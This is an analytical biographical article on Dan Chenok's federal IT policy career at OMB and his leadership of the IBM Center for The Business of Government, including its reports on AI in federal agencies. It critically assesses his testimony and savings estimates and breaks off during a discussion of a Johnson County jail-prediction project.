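# Dan Chenok, the IBM Center for The Business of Government, and Federal AI

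## Chenok's career before the IBM Center, 1986 to 2012

Dan Chenok is an American specialist in public management and a former federal official. He ran information technology policy at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, until the end of 2003. Since July 2012 he has directed the IBM Center for The Business of Government (the Center), a research centre inside IBM that funds and publishes studies of public management. Since 2018 he has also written and spoken about artificial intelligence in federal agencies.

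Chenok has degrees in history and English from Columbia and in public policy from Harvard. People consult a former budget official about federal AI because OMB writes many of the rules agencies follow when they buy and run technology. OMB has issued its instructions on AI as memoranda to agency heads, as it did for websites and computer security when Chenok worked there.

### OMB, OIRA and their hold on agencies

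OMB prepares the president's budget and sets management rules for federal agencies. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews agencies' regulations and oversees federal information policy. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the law makes OIRA responsible for the collection and dissemination of information, statistics, records management, privacy, security and information technology. GAO explained in 2002 that the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 also gave OMB's director a leading role in improving how agencies manage their IT.

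OMB directs agencies mainly through memoranda and the budget. The director sends department heads memoranda with instructions and deadlines, and OMB can keep a project out of the president's budget if the agency has ignored the instructions. Agencies must also report on their compliance, and OMB passes the computer security results to Congress, as the yearly reports in OMB's *Information Policy, IT & E-Gov* show.

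### From desk officer to branch chief

The dates below follow the job history in the National Academy of Public Administration's *Daniel Chenok*. The academy elected him a fellow in 2011.

| Years | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1988 | Congressional Office of Technology Assessment | Editor |
| 1990–1995 | OMB, in OIRA | Desk officer |
| 1995–1999 | OMB, in OIRA | Assistant branch chief |
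| 1999–2003 | OMB, in OIRA | Chief, Information Policy and Technology Branch |
| 2004–2008 | SRA International | Vice president |
| 2008–2010 | Pragmatics | Senior vice president |
| 2010–2012 | IBM Global Business Services | Partner |

The academy describes Chenok as an editor at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, but Federal Computer Week's *OMB's info tech leader to leave* describes him as an analyst who co-wrote reports on technology's effect on the economy. Before 1990 he also worked as a policy associate at Jobs for the Future, a non-profit. At OIRA he was desk officer for the departments of Education, Labor, and Health and Human Services, according to his IBM Center biography, and then assistant chief of the human resources and housing branch.

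Chenok became acting chief of technology policy at OMB in September 1999, after Bruce McConnell left to run an international centre on the Y2K computer problem. OMB gave Chenok the job permanently in 2000, so the academy's starting date of 1999 includes his months as acting chief. Nextgov's *OMB fills IT policy post* called him "a veteran technocrat" who could become the Clinton administration's "chief architect and enforcer" of technology policy. That was partly a forecast about the post, and OMB declined to make him available for an interview.

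The branch oversaw electronic government, computer security, privacy, IT budgets and the dissemination of information. OMB's documents from those years cover cookies on federal websites, electronic signatures, sharing personal data between agencies and reporting security weaknesses. Chenok advised senior White House officials on these matters and worked with the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the agencies' heads of IT. He was a career official rather than a political appointee, and stayed on when George W. Bush succeeded Bill Clinton. In *Statement of Daniel J. Chenok*, Chenok (2013) reported over 13 years at OMB and four years in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials.

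### Security as a condition of funding: M-00-07

In November 1999, OMB was looking for a way to include security in agencies' budget requests. OMB's Glenn Schlarman said in Nextgov's *OMB mulls adding information security requirements to budget regs* (1999) that most agencies added security long after a system was in place, which left weaknesses they could not fix later.

OMB's director answered on 28 February 2000 with memorandum M-00-07. Lew (2000), in *Incorporating and Funding Security in Information Systems Investments*, set five conditions for any system, new or existing, that an agency wanted in the president's budget:

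1. The security controls fit the agency's information architecture, the plan of how its systems work together.
2. The agency has counted the cost of security over the system's whole life and has written a security plan. The plan covers rules for users, training, links to other systems, monitoring, the reporting of intrusions and what happens if the system fails.
3. The agency shows how it keeps assessing risk and how its controls match the harm that misuse could do. It identifies extra controls for systems open to the public.
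4. The agency protects privacy and confidentiality.
5. The agency describes each case in which it applies stricter standards than those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for civilian agencies.

The last condition is there to control cost: Lew wanted security in proportion to risk, and an agency could overspend as well as underspend.

Lew wrote that none of this was new security policy. But beginning with fiscal year 2002, OMB would use the conditions to judge budget requests. It would consider funding IT investments only after an agency had shown that its existing systems also met the conditions, so a poorly protected old system could hold up funding for a new one.

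Agency technology managers welcomed the pressure but thought the memorandum lacked specifics, according to Nextgov's *OMB's double-edged security sword* (2000). OMB acted on the memorandum under the new president, George W. Bush. In March 2001, Nextgov's *OMB* (2001) reported that funding requests were on hold for several systems whose agencies had not shown that security was integral to them. The agencies had until the next month, when Bush's detailed budget was due, to do so.

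OMB (2000) noted in its budget instructions that officials had nicknamed the memorandum, M-00-07, "Lew's Lessons", after the 1996 "Raines Rules" on funding information systems. By December 2000 the text was part of Circular A-130, OMB's standing policy on managing information, and OMB was still reminding agencies of it in 2006. Chenok was acting chief of the branch that handled computer security when Lew signed the memorandum, but his contribution to the text is unknown.

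### FirstGov

Chenok's part in FirstGov is clearer because he told the story himself, two decades later, in the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Business of Government Stories* (2020). FirstGov.gov, now USA.gov, was the first single web portal to the whole federal government.

In Chenok's telling, the project began in Davos in 1999, when Eric Brewer, who ran the search company Inktomi, met President Clinton at the World Economic Forum. Federal agencies had some 30 million web pages and no way to search across them. Brewer offered to put everything into one search engine for free. Clinton sent him to David Barram, the head of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying. Officials soon concluded that the government could not accept the gift, so GSA wrote a one-dollar contract for the search engine and made a separate arrangement for the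 services around it.

GSA staff already had a plan for a portal called "web.gov". Barram combined the two ideas with help from Sally Katzen, OMB's deputy director for management, and Morley Winograd, who led Clinton's programme for reinventing government. They hired Deborah Diaz to manage the project. Agencies were uneasy about a new search engine searching their data, so the three also created a board of senior agency managers to win support. Chenok claims only a modest role, working with two GSA officials, Marty Wagner and Bill Piatt, on funding and coordination. The weekend before the launch in September 2000, the team discovered a coding error, and an Inktomi programmer had to interrupt a mountain hiking trip to fix it.

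Auditors at the time recognized the achievement but also raised a security problem that Chenok's account leaves out. GAO's *Electronic Government* (2000) credited the project with putting government-wide search in place rapidly and successfully, but listed site security first among four issues for the board to address. GAO's David McClure told a House panel that the portal had no comprehensive security plan, according to Route Fifty's *FirstGov portal lacks adequate defenses, GAO says* (2000). The site's developer and other officials disagreed. Seven months earlier, Lew had told every agency that a system without such a plan could lose its funding.

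### The E-Government Act and FISMA

President George W. Bush made electronic government one of five priorities for managing the executive branch, and in 2001 OMB hired Mark Forman to lead the work. Chenok's branch and Forman's office became a single staff, with Chenok as a deputy. Their first large effort, Project Quicksilver, gathered more than 50 proposals for online services, and a council of senior agency managers chose 25 of them.

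Members of Congress wanted a bill that would give such work a basis in law and create a federal chief information officer inside OMB, but OMB resisted. GCN's *OMB balks at e-gov bill* (2001) reported that OMB's deputy director, Sean O'Keefe, told a Senate committee there was "a fundamental philosophical difference" between the bill and the president's vision.

This account of the negotiations comes largely from Chenok's recollections for the IBM Center for The Business of Government. OMB's leaders agreed to negotiate and chose Chenok, their senior career IT official, as the administration's lead negotiator. For about nine months he met with aides to Senators Joseph Lieberman and Fred Thompson and with McClure, the GAO official who had criticised FirstGov. The last dispute was over the new post. Mitch Daniels, then OMB's director, objected to the title of chief information officer and did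 not want another OMB position that needed Senate confirmation. The negotiators agreed to title the post administrator and let the president fill it without a Senate vote.

U.S. Congress' *E-Government Act of 2002* (2002) supports his account of the result. It created an Office of Electronic Government in OMB under an administrator whom the president appoints, although its opening lines still call for "a Federal Chief Information Officer". The administrator was to work with the head of OIRA on IT investment, security and privacy, so two offices now shared the areas that Chenok's branch had covered.

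To get the bill through the House, its backers added measures by Representative Tom Davis. One was the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which requires agencies to run information security programmes and report on them. Bush signed the combined bill on 17 December 2002.

### Privacy impact assessments: M-03-22

Nextgov's *OMB honing privacy guidance* (2003) says that Section 208 of the E-Government Act made the first major changes to federal privacy policy since the Privacy Act of 1974. The section requires agencies to assess the privacy effects of new systems, and it left OMB to explain how. OMB expected to finish the guidance by April 2003 but issued it that September as memorandum M-03-22. The document is dated September 26, while OMB's list gives September 30.

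Bolten (2003), in *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act*, defined a privacy impact assessment as an analysis of how an agency handles information. It checks that the handling is lawful, works out the risks of holding information that identifies people, and examines safeguards and alternatives that would reduce them. An agency proceeds as follows:

1. **Decide whether the duty applies.** It does before an agency builds or buys a system that handles identifiable information about members of the public, and before it starts a new electronic collection from ten or more people. It also applies when a change creates new privacy risks, for example when an agency merges databases, moves paper records online or regularly brings in data from commercial suppliers. National security systems and minor changes are exempt.
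2. **Describe the information.** The agency sets out what it will collect and why, how it will use the information, with whom it will share it, how people can refuse or consent, how it will keep the information secure, and whether it is creating a "system of records" under the Privacy Act.
3. **Record the choices.** The agency identifies what it decided about the system as a result of the assessment. For a major system it must also analyse the alternatives and give reasons for the final design. For a simple, routine database it may use a checklist.
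4. **Obtain a review.** The chief information officer or another senior official approves the document. The reviewer cannot be the person who is buying the system or who carried out the assessment.
5. **Submit and publish.** The agency sends the assessment to OMB with its funding request and makes it public, unless publication would expose classified or sensitive material or weaken security.
6. **Keep it current.** The agency updates the assessment when its handling of information changes, and reports to OMB each year.

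In the third step, an agency must go beyond description and state what it chose as a result of the assessment. The fifth step ties privacy to the budget, much as M-00-07 had done for security. Assessments for fiscal 2005 budget requests were due on 3 October 2003, a week after the memorandum's date, but OMB had announced that deadline earlier.

Joshua Bolten, by then OMB's director, signed M-03-22. It lists as a staff contact Eva Kleederman, a policy analyst in Chenok's branch who had also discussed the drafting with the press. Chenok headed the branch and had negotiated the underlying law. That is good reason to connect him with the policy, but it doesn't prove that he wrote the guidance.

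### Contractor, transition adviser and board chairman

Chenok left OMB that December. Federal Computer Week called him "a central figure in e-government efforts", and Route Fifty's *OMB personnel changes* called him "well-respected" and noted that OMB's "revolving door" was still turning. Both were short personnel notices that did not check the praise against results. Chenok then joined SRA International, a government contractor, whose president, Renato DiPentima, said he expected him to help "grow our business". Washington Technology's *Chenok leaves SRA for Pragmatics* (2008) says he had been at SRA since 2003, but he was due to start after 1 January 2004. In February 2008 he moved to Pragmatics, another contractor, to run its work for civilian agencies.

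After the 2008 election, Chenok joined Barack Obama's transition team. Sources disagree about his rank in its policy group on technology, innovation and government reform. Nextgov's *Dan Chenok heads to IBM in June* (2010) called him "government group leader", while the Obama-Biden Transition's *Policy Working Groups* lists him as an ordinary member under three other leaders. Both may be right, since the group had four sub-teams, one of them on innovation and government, and the list does not name the sub-team leaders. He also served on the team that reviewed OMB, where he covered electronic government and OIRA. Nextgov's *Federal 100* (2010), an award notice and therefore likely to be generous, credited him with contributing to Obama's Open Government Memorandum, which led to an OMB directive on the subject.

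By 2009 Chenok was also chairman of the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board. Congress created the board in the Computer Security Act of 1987, and FISMA later renamed it and amended its mandate. The board advises NIST, the secretary of commerce and OMB's director on the security and privacy of unclassified federal systems.

In May 2009, the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which Chenok chaired, criticised his old office in a report led by board member Ari Schwartz. *Toward A 21st Century Framework for Federal Government Privacy Policy* (2009) found that the White House had given agencies little guidance on privacy and that no administration had systematically updated OMB's Privacy Act guidance since 1975. It cited a 2003 GAO finding that OMB had offered agencies little or no help with questions about the Act since 2000, a period when Chenok ran the branch responsible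 for privacy. The board asked OMB to hire a full-time chief privacy officer. It also urged Congress to amend section 208, which Chenok had helped to negotiate, so that the law clearly covered data from commercial sources. M-03-22 had not required an assessment when an agency queried a commercial database only occasionally.

Chenok joined IBM in June 2010. He led technology strategy services for government, health care and education customers in the company's consulting business. He was also a senior fellow at the Center, responsible for research on government technology and management. Nextgov's *The Chenok era dawns at IBM center* (2012) reports that he was still chairman of the advisory board in June 2012, when IBM chose him to succeed Jonathan Breul as the Center's executive director.

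## Running the IBM Center and testifying to Congress, 2012 to 2017

Chenok took charge of the Center on 1 July 2012, when Jonathan Breul retired. The Center had funded research since 1998 and also broadcast *The Business of Government Hour*, a weekly radio programme about government executives. Steve Kelman, a Harvard professor of public management and a columnist for Federal Computer Week, said in that publication that the Center had become "an important source of funding for public administration research". He expected Chenok to continue Breul's work and hoped he would succeed in "fighting for resources for this effort inside IBM".

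### How a question becomes a report

Chenok described the Center's method in Tech Transforms' *AI*, a podcast episode of about 2022 in which he mainly discussed artificial intelligence. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *IBM Center Research Announcement* (2025) gives the current terms for authors, which may differ from those of his first years. The process runs as follows:

1. The Center asks government leaders which problems they need help with. For its 2025–26 agenda it also consulted academics and non-profit organizations.
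2. It publishes a research agenda. The current one has five areas: partnerships between sectors, financial and operational effectiveness, technology, the use of data, and the government workforce.
3. Researchers send in proposals of up to 1,500 words, in spring or autumn. They must work in a university, a non-profit or journalism, or have an affiliation with such an organization. Government employees may apply, but the Center does not pay them.
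4. The Center reviews the proposals and picks those it considers most relevant. Applicants hear back in about ten weeks.
5. The author receives $20,000 and has six months to write 10,000 to 12,000 words.
6. The Center checks the draft against the proposal, may suggest edits, and publishes the report free of charge.

Some work skips the call for proposals. An agency brings a question, and the Center convenes experts or hires an academic to answer it.

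By Chenok's figures, the Center receives 50 to 75 proposals in each half-yearly round and funds five or six of them. That is between 7 and 12 percent, which he summed up as "about one in ten". At that rate the Center would commission 10 to 12 reports a year and, at the present stipend, pay authors a total of $200,000 to $240,000. The Center's *Connecting Research to Practice* puts the number of researchers who have received awards at almost 1,000.

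Reviewers judge proposals on whether the report would be timely and clear and give managers recommendations they can act on. The Center's *2011 Call for Research Report Proposals* (2011) quoted an academic journal's remark that the Center wanted practical findings, "not just theory and concepts". Kelman thought the Center's reports were generally better than those consulting firms write in-house, though usually not rigorous enough for a scholarly journal.

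### Independence from IBM

Chenok told Tech Transforms that the Center is "an independent think tank of sorts in IBM". He said it works alongside IBM's business teams to learn about good practice in AI, but does not deliver AI services. An agency can ask the Center for advice on an AI strategy, but carrying out the strategy is a job for what he called "our business partners", meaning IBM and the companies it works with.

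IBM pays for the Center and sells AI to the agencies that read the Center's reports. Chenok also appears at IBM's sales events. On 9 June 2026, IBM held a conference for federal technology buyers at Nationals Park, the baseball stadium in Washington. According to MeriTalk's *Think Gov 2026* (2026), the theme was success with "AI, Automation, Data, and Hybrid Cloud", and the programme listed Chenok as an IBM speaker. He moderated a panel on preventing fraud and payment errors. MeriTalk's *Welcome to IBM Think Gov 2026* (2026) lists the panellists as officials from the agency that runs Medicare and from the Treasury, the head of a non-profit alliance, and the consultant who leads IBM's work in that field. In another session, a director of watsonx, IBM's AI product line, explained how agencies could copy IBM's own productivity gains.

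Chenok also sits on the advisory board of IBM's Center for Government Cybersecurity, which he described as a place where government clients could easily reach the company's various capabilities.

The research announcement contains no rule on conflicts of interest and no guarantee that IBM will not interfere with an author's conclusions, though IBM may have such rules elsewhere. Authors keep the rights to their research and can publish it where they like if they cite the Center's support, so IBM could not easily suppress an unwelcome finding. But the Center arranges outside peer review of a manuscript only on request. No published criticism of the Center's independence is known.

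IBM's interests could have more influence on the choice of subjects. In the technology section of its announcement, the IBM Center asks for "research that highlights how technology can bring substantial benefits to government". It names automation and hybrid cloud among the tools, and IBM promotes both at its conference. These terms are common in the industry, and the Center also asks researchers whether case studies of AI raise concerns. Still, a proposal to study whether an agency should have bought an AI system at all would fit the request poorly.

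The Center also puts its name on work by people who have no independence from IBM. IBM executives wrote or edited the two reports Chenok relied on most when he testified to Congress in 2013.

### Cloud computing, July 2012

Chenok first testified as director on 25 July 2012, less than a month into the job, before a House Judiciary subcommittee. The hearing was about cloud computing and "the issues facing American innovators", according to the title page of the House Judiciary Committee's *Cloud Computing* (2012).

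Cloud computing lets an organization use computers, storage and software over a network instead of running its own. Chenok (2012) told the subcommittee that cloud computing would help agencies do their work and cut their costs. Customers pay only for the capacity they use, and providers can share otherwise idle machines among them. He cited a Brookings Institution study in which agencies generally saved between 25 and 50 percent. The same study referred to other estimates from 39 to 99 percent, a range too wide to be much help in predicting what any one agency would save.

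He was more cautious about how agencies should move to the cloud. Some existing applications do not run efficiently there, so an agency should first collect data on how people use them, then decide which to move, in what order, and which to retire. It should also adapt its procedures to a standard commercial service, because if every customer demands changes, the provider loses the economies of scale that make the service cheap.

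Chenok argued that central storage could be more secure than traditional systems. A provider can detect an attack across many machines and quickly send a fix to all of them, and an employee can lose a laptop without losing the data. His argument drew on the work of the federal advisory board he still chaired.

He also opposed laws that would force providers to keep data inside a particular country, except for material such as national security information. More than a dozen countries had drafted or were considering such laws. Chenok preferred contracts that settle which country's law applies, and agreements between governments to recognize each other's privacy rules. He cited a white paper from the law firm Hogan Lovells that compared ten countries and found that all of them could make a cloud provider hand over customer data, often including data stored abroad. Keeping data at home would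 therefore protect it less than people assumed.

IBM sold cloud services around the world and stood to gain from several of these positions. In his statement, Chenok gave his job title at IBM but did not mention that the company sold cloud services. His call for open standards was less obviously in IBM's interest, because such standards make it easier for customers to switch providers.

### Government transformation, June 2013

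On 18 June 2013 Chenok appeared at a House Oversight Committee hearing called "Reinventing Government". David Walker, a former head of GAO, was there to propose a commission of seven people who would recommend ways to make the government more efficient. Congress would have to vote on the recommendations, preferably without amending them. Chenok said that such a commission could be effective and suggested what it might work on. In his written statement, Chenok listed six "drivers for change", on which the Center was about to invite research:

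1. Cutting costs in ways that also make agencies more effective.
2. Innovation, such as bringing a new technology into an agency's daily work.
3. Closer cooperation between support functions, such as finance and IT, and the programmes they serve.
4. Using information about performance to make decisions as well as to track progress.
5. Understanding and explaining risks, from national security to privacy.
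6. Leadership that agencies share when a problem crosses their boundaries.

Much of the statement was about speed. It drew on *Fast Government*, a Center publication edited by Charles Prow, a managing partner at IBM. Chenok wanted agencies to treat time as a measure of performance, because a tight enough deadline makes people redesign a process instead of hurrying through it. Agencies once had six months after the end of the fiscal year to submit their audited accounts. When OMB cut this to six weeks, agencies had to rethink how they produced the accounts.

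But Chenok thought that a campaign against red tape might be "a wrong emphasis for government", where process is often "a safeguard, not a barrier". Many procedures, such as privacy impact assessments, exist to remove a risk, and managers who want to move faster have to reconsider how much that risk matters.

J. David Cox, president of the American Federation of Government Employees union, attacked both the commission and the standard Chenok recommended. Private-sector best practices "are about profit maximization", he wrote in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Reinventing Government* (2013). Agencies have duties that companies lack, such as giving veterans preference in hiring. Cox also expected contractors to lobby the commissioners for more outsourcing. His objection is weaker against some of Chenok's ideas. For example, agencies can merge their payroll systems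 without giving up any public duty or hiring a contractor.

### The trillion-dollar estimate

In his written statement, Chenok also said that commercial practices could help reduce the cost of federal operations by up to $1 trillion over ten years. He left the figure out of his spoken statement and out of the summary he wrote for the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2013) the next day. Representative Kerry Bentivolio raised it and asked whether savings on that scale meant the government was involved in too much. Chenok answered that the figure concerned how efficiently the government did its existing work, and called it "admittedly an estimate." The Center's report had taken savings that companies and other levels of government had made and applied them to the federal budget.

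The calculation is in Prow, Hines and Prieto, in *Strategies to Cut Costs and Improve Performance*, which the Center published in 2010. All three authors were executives in IBM's consulting business. Their estimate has seven parts:

| Strategy | Savings over ten years | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidate IT | $150–200 billion | 20 to 30 percent off spending of $78 billion a year |
| Streamline supply chains | More than $500 billion | IBM's experience, applied to purchases of $550 billion a year |
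| Reduce energy use | $20 billion | IBM's call centres; better management of buildings and vehicles |
| Move to shared services | $50 billion | Four British government cases with savings of 20 to 30 percent |
| Find improper payments with analytics | $200 billion | Doubling the savings the government already expected |
| Replace field offices and paper with online services | $30 billion | Australian and Canadian programmes |
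| Earn money from government assets | $150 billion | Selling buildings, raising fees, turning air traffic control into a corporation |

The parts add up to between $1.10 trillion and $1.15 trillion, which supports the headline figure, but the assumptions behind them are much weaker. Supply chains account for $500 billion, more than two fifths of the total, and to save that much, agencies would have to cut about 9 percent from everything they buy, starting in the first year. The authors considered IBM "a reasonable point of comparison" because it had eliminated $25 billion in costs over a decade. They also cited $2.5 billion in savings and avoided costs at the Postal Service, which, unlike IBM, is a public body.

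Results at the time were far smaller. John Kamensky, Chenok's colleague at the Center, had testified to the same committee four months earlier. According to Kamensky (2013), in *Statement of John M. Kamensky*, the government's programme for pooling its purchases saved $388 million in fiscal year 2012. GAO thought savings of 10 percent, or up to $50 billion, were possible, about 130 times as much. The programme was small, and GAO found that it did not yet cover the goods and services on which agencies spent most, so larger savings were possible. But the government was still far from the path the estimate assumed.

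There is better evidence for shared services, in which one provider does routine work for several agencies, but the expected savings are smaller. When the government reduced 26 payroll systems to four, the Environmental Protection Agency's cost per employee fell from $270 to $90, and the Department of Health and Human Services saw a similar drop. The two agencies together saved about $14 million a year, while the estimate depends on saving $5 billion a year from shared services across government. Kamensky also mentioned a shared personnel programme, which the government projected would save up to $1.6 billion by 2015.

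Some of what Chenok called "reduced costs of federal operations" would not come from cheaper operations. The $150 billion from assets is mostly income from sales and fees, and the $200 billion for improper payments is money that agencies pay out by mistake in benefits, grants and refunds. Both sums would help the budget, and together they make up nearly a third of the total.

Chenok also said that support functions such as personnel, contracting and supply chains average about 30 percent of operating costs in government and 15 percent in business. He added that "the precise numbers may not compare well" but thought they suggested room for savings. The caveat is needed because Chenok took the comparison from Kamensky's testimony, which gives no source for either percentage. Neither figure appears in the 2010 report, and none of its seven estimates depends on them. If agencies did cut support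 costs by 15 percent of their operating budgets, those budgets would have to total about $670 billion a year to save a trillion dollars in ten years, and neither man said what the total was.

Chenok's other support was *One Trillion Reasons*, a report by the Technology CEO Council, an association of technology companies, which he said had "echoed" the Center's findings. IBM's chief executive, Sam Palmisano, sat on the council when it issued the report (Fortune, 2017), so the report is not independent confirmation. Prow and colleagues did cite two outside estimates of similar size. The consulting firm McKinsey had put the possible savings at $450 billion to $1.3 trillion over ten years, and Paul Light of New York University had suggested $1 trillion, mainly from cutting the workforce. These estimates make the size of IBM's figure less unusual, but they do not test its seven parts.

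The trillion-dollar figure is best read as an upper limit, as Chenok's "up to" suggests, for a government that adopts every measure at once and does as well as IBM says it did. He also told the committee that savings would reach the budget only if Congress and the administration agreed which programmes would save money and then lowered those programmes' funding limits. Otherwise an agency could spend what it had saved on something else.

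### IT acquisition, May 2014

On 8 May 2014, Chenok testified to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on how to buy information technology successfully. He spoke for the Industry Advisory Council, of which he was executive vice chair. Nearly 500 companies belonged to the council, which advises an organization of government IT officials. Chenok disclosed that he worked for IBM, a council member, and had previously worked for two other members, SRA and Pragmatics.

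He presented a framework called "7-S for Success", which government and industry members had drawn up together. Its first three factors deal with the people above and around a project, and the other four with the work itself:

1. Everyone with a stake in the project commits to it, under a senior official with access to the head of the agency.
2. A skilled manager leads a team that includes budget, legal, contracting and technical staff.
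3. Leaders review the whole programme regularly and bring problems into the open early.
4. A shared plan covers both the technology and the way people will work with it.
5. The agency buys in modules, so that it can judge the value of each before it pays for more.
6. Developers build software in small releases and get frequent feedback from users.
7. Testing of security and performance begins early and continues throughout.

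The last factor resembles M-00-07, OMB's security memorandum of 2000. In 2014 Chenok warned against turning such principles into a checklist, saying that a focus on compliance could overwhelm leaders' efforts to use IT as a strategic asset.

He also explained why agencies cannot simply copy companies. Agencies may have to plan a budget up to 30 months before they spend the money. They also have more old systems to replace, laws and rules that take a long time to change, and public attention that magnifies their failures. He had said less about these differences in 2013, when his main qualification was that the cost figures might not be comparable.

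Chenok recommended that agencies buy commercial IT and use shared services rather than build systems from scratch. This suits the council's members, who sell such products, although the council says it is neutral between vendors and is not a lobby. The advice also has merit, because an agency takes on less risk when it buys a working product than when it commissions a new one. The statement draws on members' experience and gives no results from projects that followed all seven steps.

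### The savings claim returns in 2017

The Technology CEO Council published a second trillion-dollar savings estimate, *The Government We Need*, in January 2017. The IBM Center took part in this one, according to its *Transforming Government Through Technology*. Chenok had told Congress that the first figure was an estimate, but the Center's article about the new report, *Investing in Technology Can Enable Government to Transform Service Delivery*, said the report "shows" that agencies can save more than $1 trillion in ten years.

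The council had changed its list of recommendations, and "cognitive computing", a term for AI that IBM used to market its Watson system, was now third. Fortune wrote that IBM in particular had been "doubling down" on the business opportunity.

Chenok did not discuss AI in his three statements to Congress, apart from some remarks on predictive analytics, and he is not known to have testified about it since. His official IBM Center biography mentions no such testimony, but this is weak evidence that he gave none, because it also omits his other appearances before Congress.

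## First work on AI in government, 2018 to 2024

In January 2018, a year after the second trillion-dollar estimate, the Center and the Partnership for Public Service published *The Future Has Begun*, a smaller and more careful study of AI in government. The Partnership is a nonprofit that works to improve the federal civil service. The researchers interviewed 14 people from 10 organizations between June and October 2017 and wrote up four cases. Everyone they interviewed led AI research or an AI project, and people in that position tend to be hopeful about AI.

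| Organization | Purpose of the software | Results known by January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California, with police and wildlife rangers | Predict where poachers will strike and vary patrol routes | Rangers found snares where the software sent them; the effect on poaching was unknown |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Put codes on about 300,000 accounts of workplace injuries a year | Software assigned 5 percent of codes in the first year and nearly half by 2016 |
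| Johnson County, Kansas | Predict who will go back to jail | 102 of the 200 people it picked had gone to jail in the test year |
| US Air Force | Answer questions about purchasing rules | None; staff were still loading documents |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics had the best evidence. Its staff used to spend about 25,000 hours a year reading the accounts and choosing codes. In 2014 the bureau began using the software for the easiest task, recognizing occupations (such as "RN" for registered nurse), and later added injuries and parts of the body. Staff still coded the cases that needed judgment. According to one of the bureau's economists, the software was more accurate on average than a trained person.

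Chenok and Max Stier, the Partnership's president, signed the preface, which compared AI with the telephone and the internet and expected it to change how public servants work. The preface gave no figure for savings, but the introduction cited an estimate from the consulting firm Deloitte that AI could save the government up to $41.1 billion a year. None of the four cases tests that estimate. IBM's business side was also involved in the study through Claude Yusti, a member of the project team who led IBM's work on AI for federal agencies. A footnote discloses that both of the Air Force's contractors used IBM's Watson.

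The two organizations advised agencies to start by deciding which tasks AI could make easier, budgeting for the staff time needed to set it up, and running a small pilot. Agencies would also need good data and outside experts, especially from universities. The organizations left bias, privacy and the effect on jobs for later work.

### Jobs, skills and ethics, 2018 and 2019

They took up jobs in a second report in February 2019. It drew on two roundtables and a set of interviews in 2018, with 43 participants in all, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *More Than Meets AI*. The participants expected AI to take over routine paperwork first. A tax examiner, for example, would spend less time recording ordinary returns and more time following up on those the software had marked as doubtful. Yusti, Sokolova and colleagues (2019), in *More Than Meets AI*, a post on the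 Center's website, set out the seven recommendations:

1. Agency leaders tell employees early and often how AI may alter their work, and keep track of what changes.
2. OMB includes AI in the goals it sets for several agencies at once.
3. Agencies train employees in dealing with the public, including listening and negotiation.
4. Recruiters test applicants for the same skills.
5. The government pays for continuing training in technology and data.
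6. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, considers a separate job category for AI.
7. OMB and the General Services Administration set up a team to bring in AI specialists from companies for limited periods.

The third and fourth recommendations assume that agencies will use the hours they save to serve the public. An agency could also cut staff, and the participants expected mainly routine jobs to disappear. In their introduction, *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Work of Government*, the Partnership and the Center judged that the opportunities "far outweigh the challenges", though they had not measured either.

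The discussions behind the report were more sceptical in places. Route Fifty's *How can AI help government improve?*, an account of the October 2018 roundtable, includes a story about a Rust Belt city that spent time and money on an AI system while its residents wanted their potholes fixed.

Chenok's own views are easier to identify in a June 2019 post on the last of four roundtables, which dealt with ethics and risk. The post (Sokolova 2019, in *More Than Meets AI*) names Sokolova as co-author, and a headline on the trade site ExecutiveBiz credited the arguments to Chenok, so he probably wrote it with her. They worried that officials would trust algorithms too much, particularly neural networks, whose reasoning is hard to trace. If the data behind an algorithm misrepresent part of the population, nobody may notice.

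Sokolova and her co-author proposed cost-benefit analysis, which OIRA has long used on regulations. An agency would weigh possible harms, such as discrimination, against benefits, such as lives saved, and repeat the analysis as the system changed. It would also compare the risks of using AI with those of leaving the decision to people alone. They wanted agencies to count harms that have no price, but did not explain how to weigh a loss of privacy against a saving in dollars. Canada had a simpler method. Its agencies rated each proposed system from 1 to 4 for its likely impact, published the rating, and had obligations that depended on it.

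### Chenok's view of AI in 2022

Around the middle of 2022, Chenok told Tech Transforms that AI "basically means systems that learn over time" and that help people do their jobs better by giving them information sooner. It can find the one anomaly in a mass of records that would take an analyst weeks to find. Learning over time is a good description of machine learning, but helping people do their jobs is more of a hope, because a system that learns from data is still AI if it makes a caseworker's job harder.

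He took his model for using AI from US Special Operations Command, whose chief data officer had described three uses:

- **The mission.** AI helps soldiers in the field decide quickly where to move or when to fall back.
- **Joined-up data.** It brings together information from across the Defense Department and delivers it to the people who need it.
- **The back office.** It improves finance, personnel and IT systems.

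Chenok thought any agency could copy this. The Department of Education, for instance, needs data from the family, the college and often a bank to award a student loan, and all of them should be able to follow the application at the same time. He thought agencies had mostly heard about AI for customer service and office work, and the command's plan interested him because it began with the mission.

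He also said that government tends to "lag a few years" behind business in applying new technology, even though it often funds the original research. He reasoned that companies adopt technology quickly to get ahead of competitors, an incentive agencies don't have. This is plausible, but he offered no figures, and the 2018 report includes exceptions. Police at Los Angeles airport began using AI to vary their patrols in 2007, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics was using it to code injuries by 2014. When the hosts asked for the next big leap in technology, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Chenok named quantum computing.

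### The Kansas county

In the same conversation, Chenok gave Johnson County, Kansas, as an example of technology improving people's lives. He said the county used AI to compare people who returned to prison with people who did not, then designed programmes to make prisoners more like the second group. According to Chenok, the county "saw a measurable improvement in recidivism", with fewer people returning to prison.

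The original project worked differently. In *Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized Interventions*, Salomon, Bauman and colleagues (2017) wanted to find people likely to go to the county jail so that mental health workers could contact them beforehand. The team, most of them at the University of Chicago, joined the county's jail, ambulance and mental health records and gave the software 252 facts about each person, such as age and number of past bookings. They trained models on one year's records to predict jail bookings in the next, and kept 2015 for the final test. The county could reach about 200 people a year, so the team checked the 200 with the highest scores.

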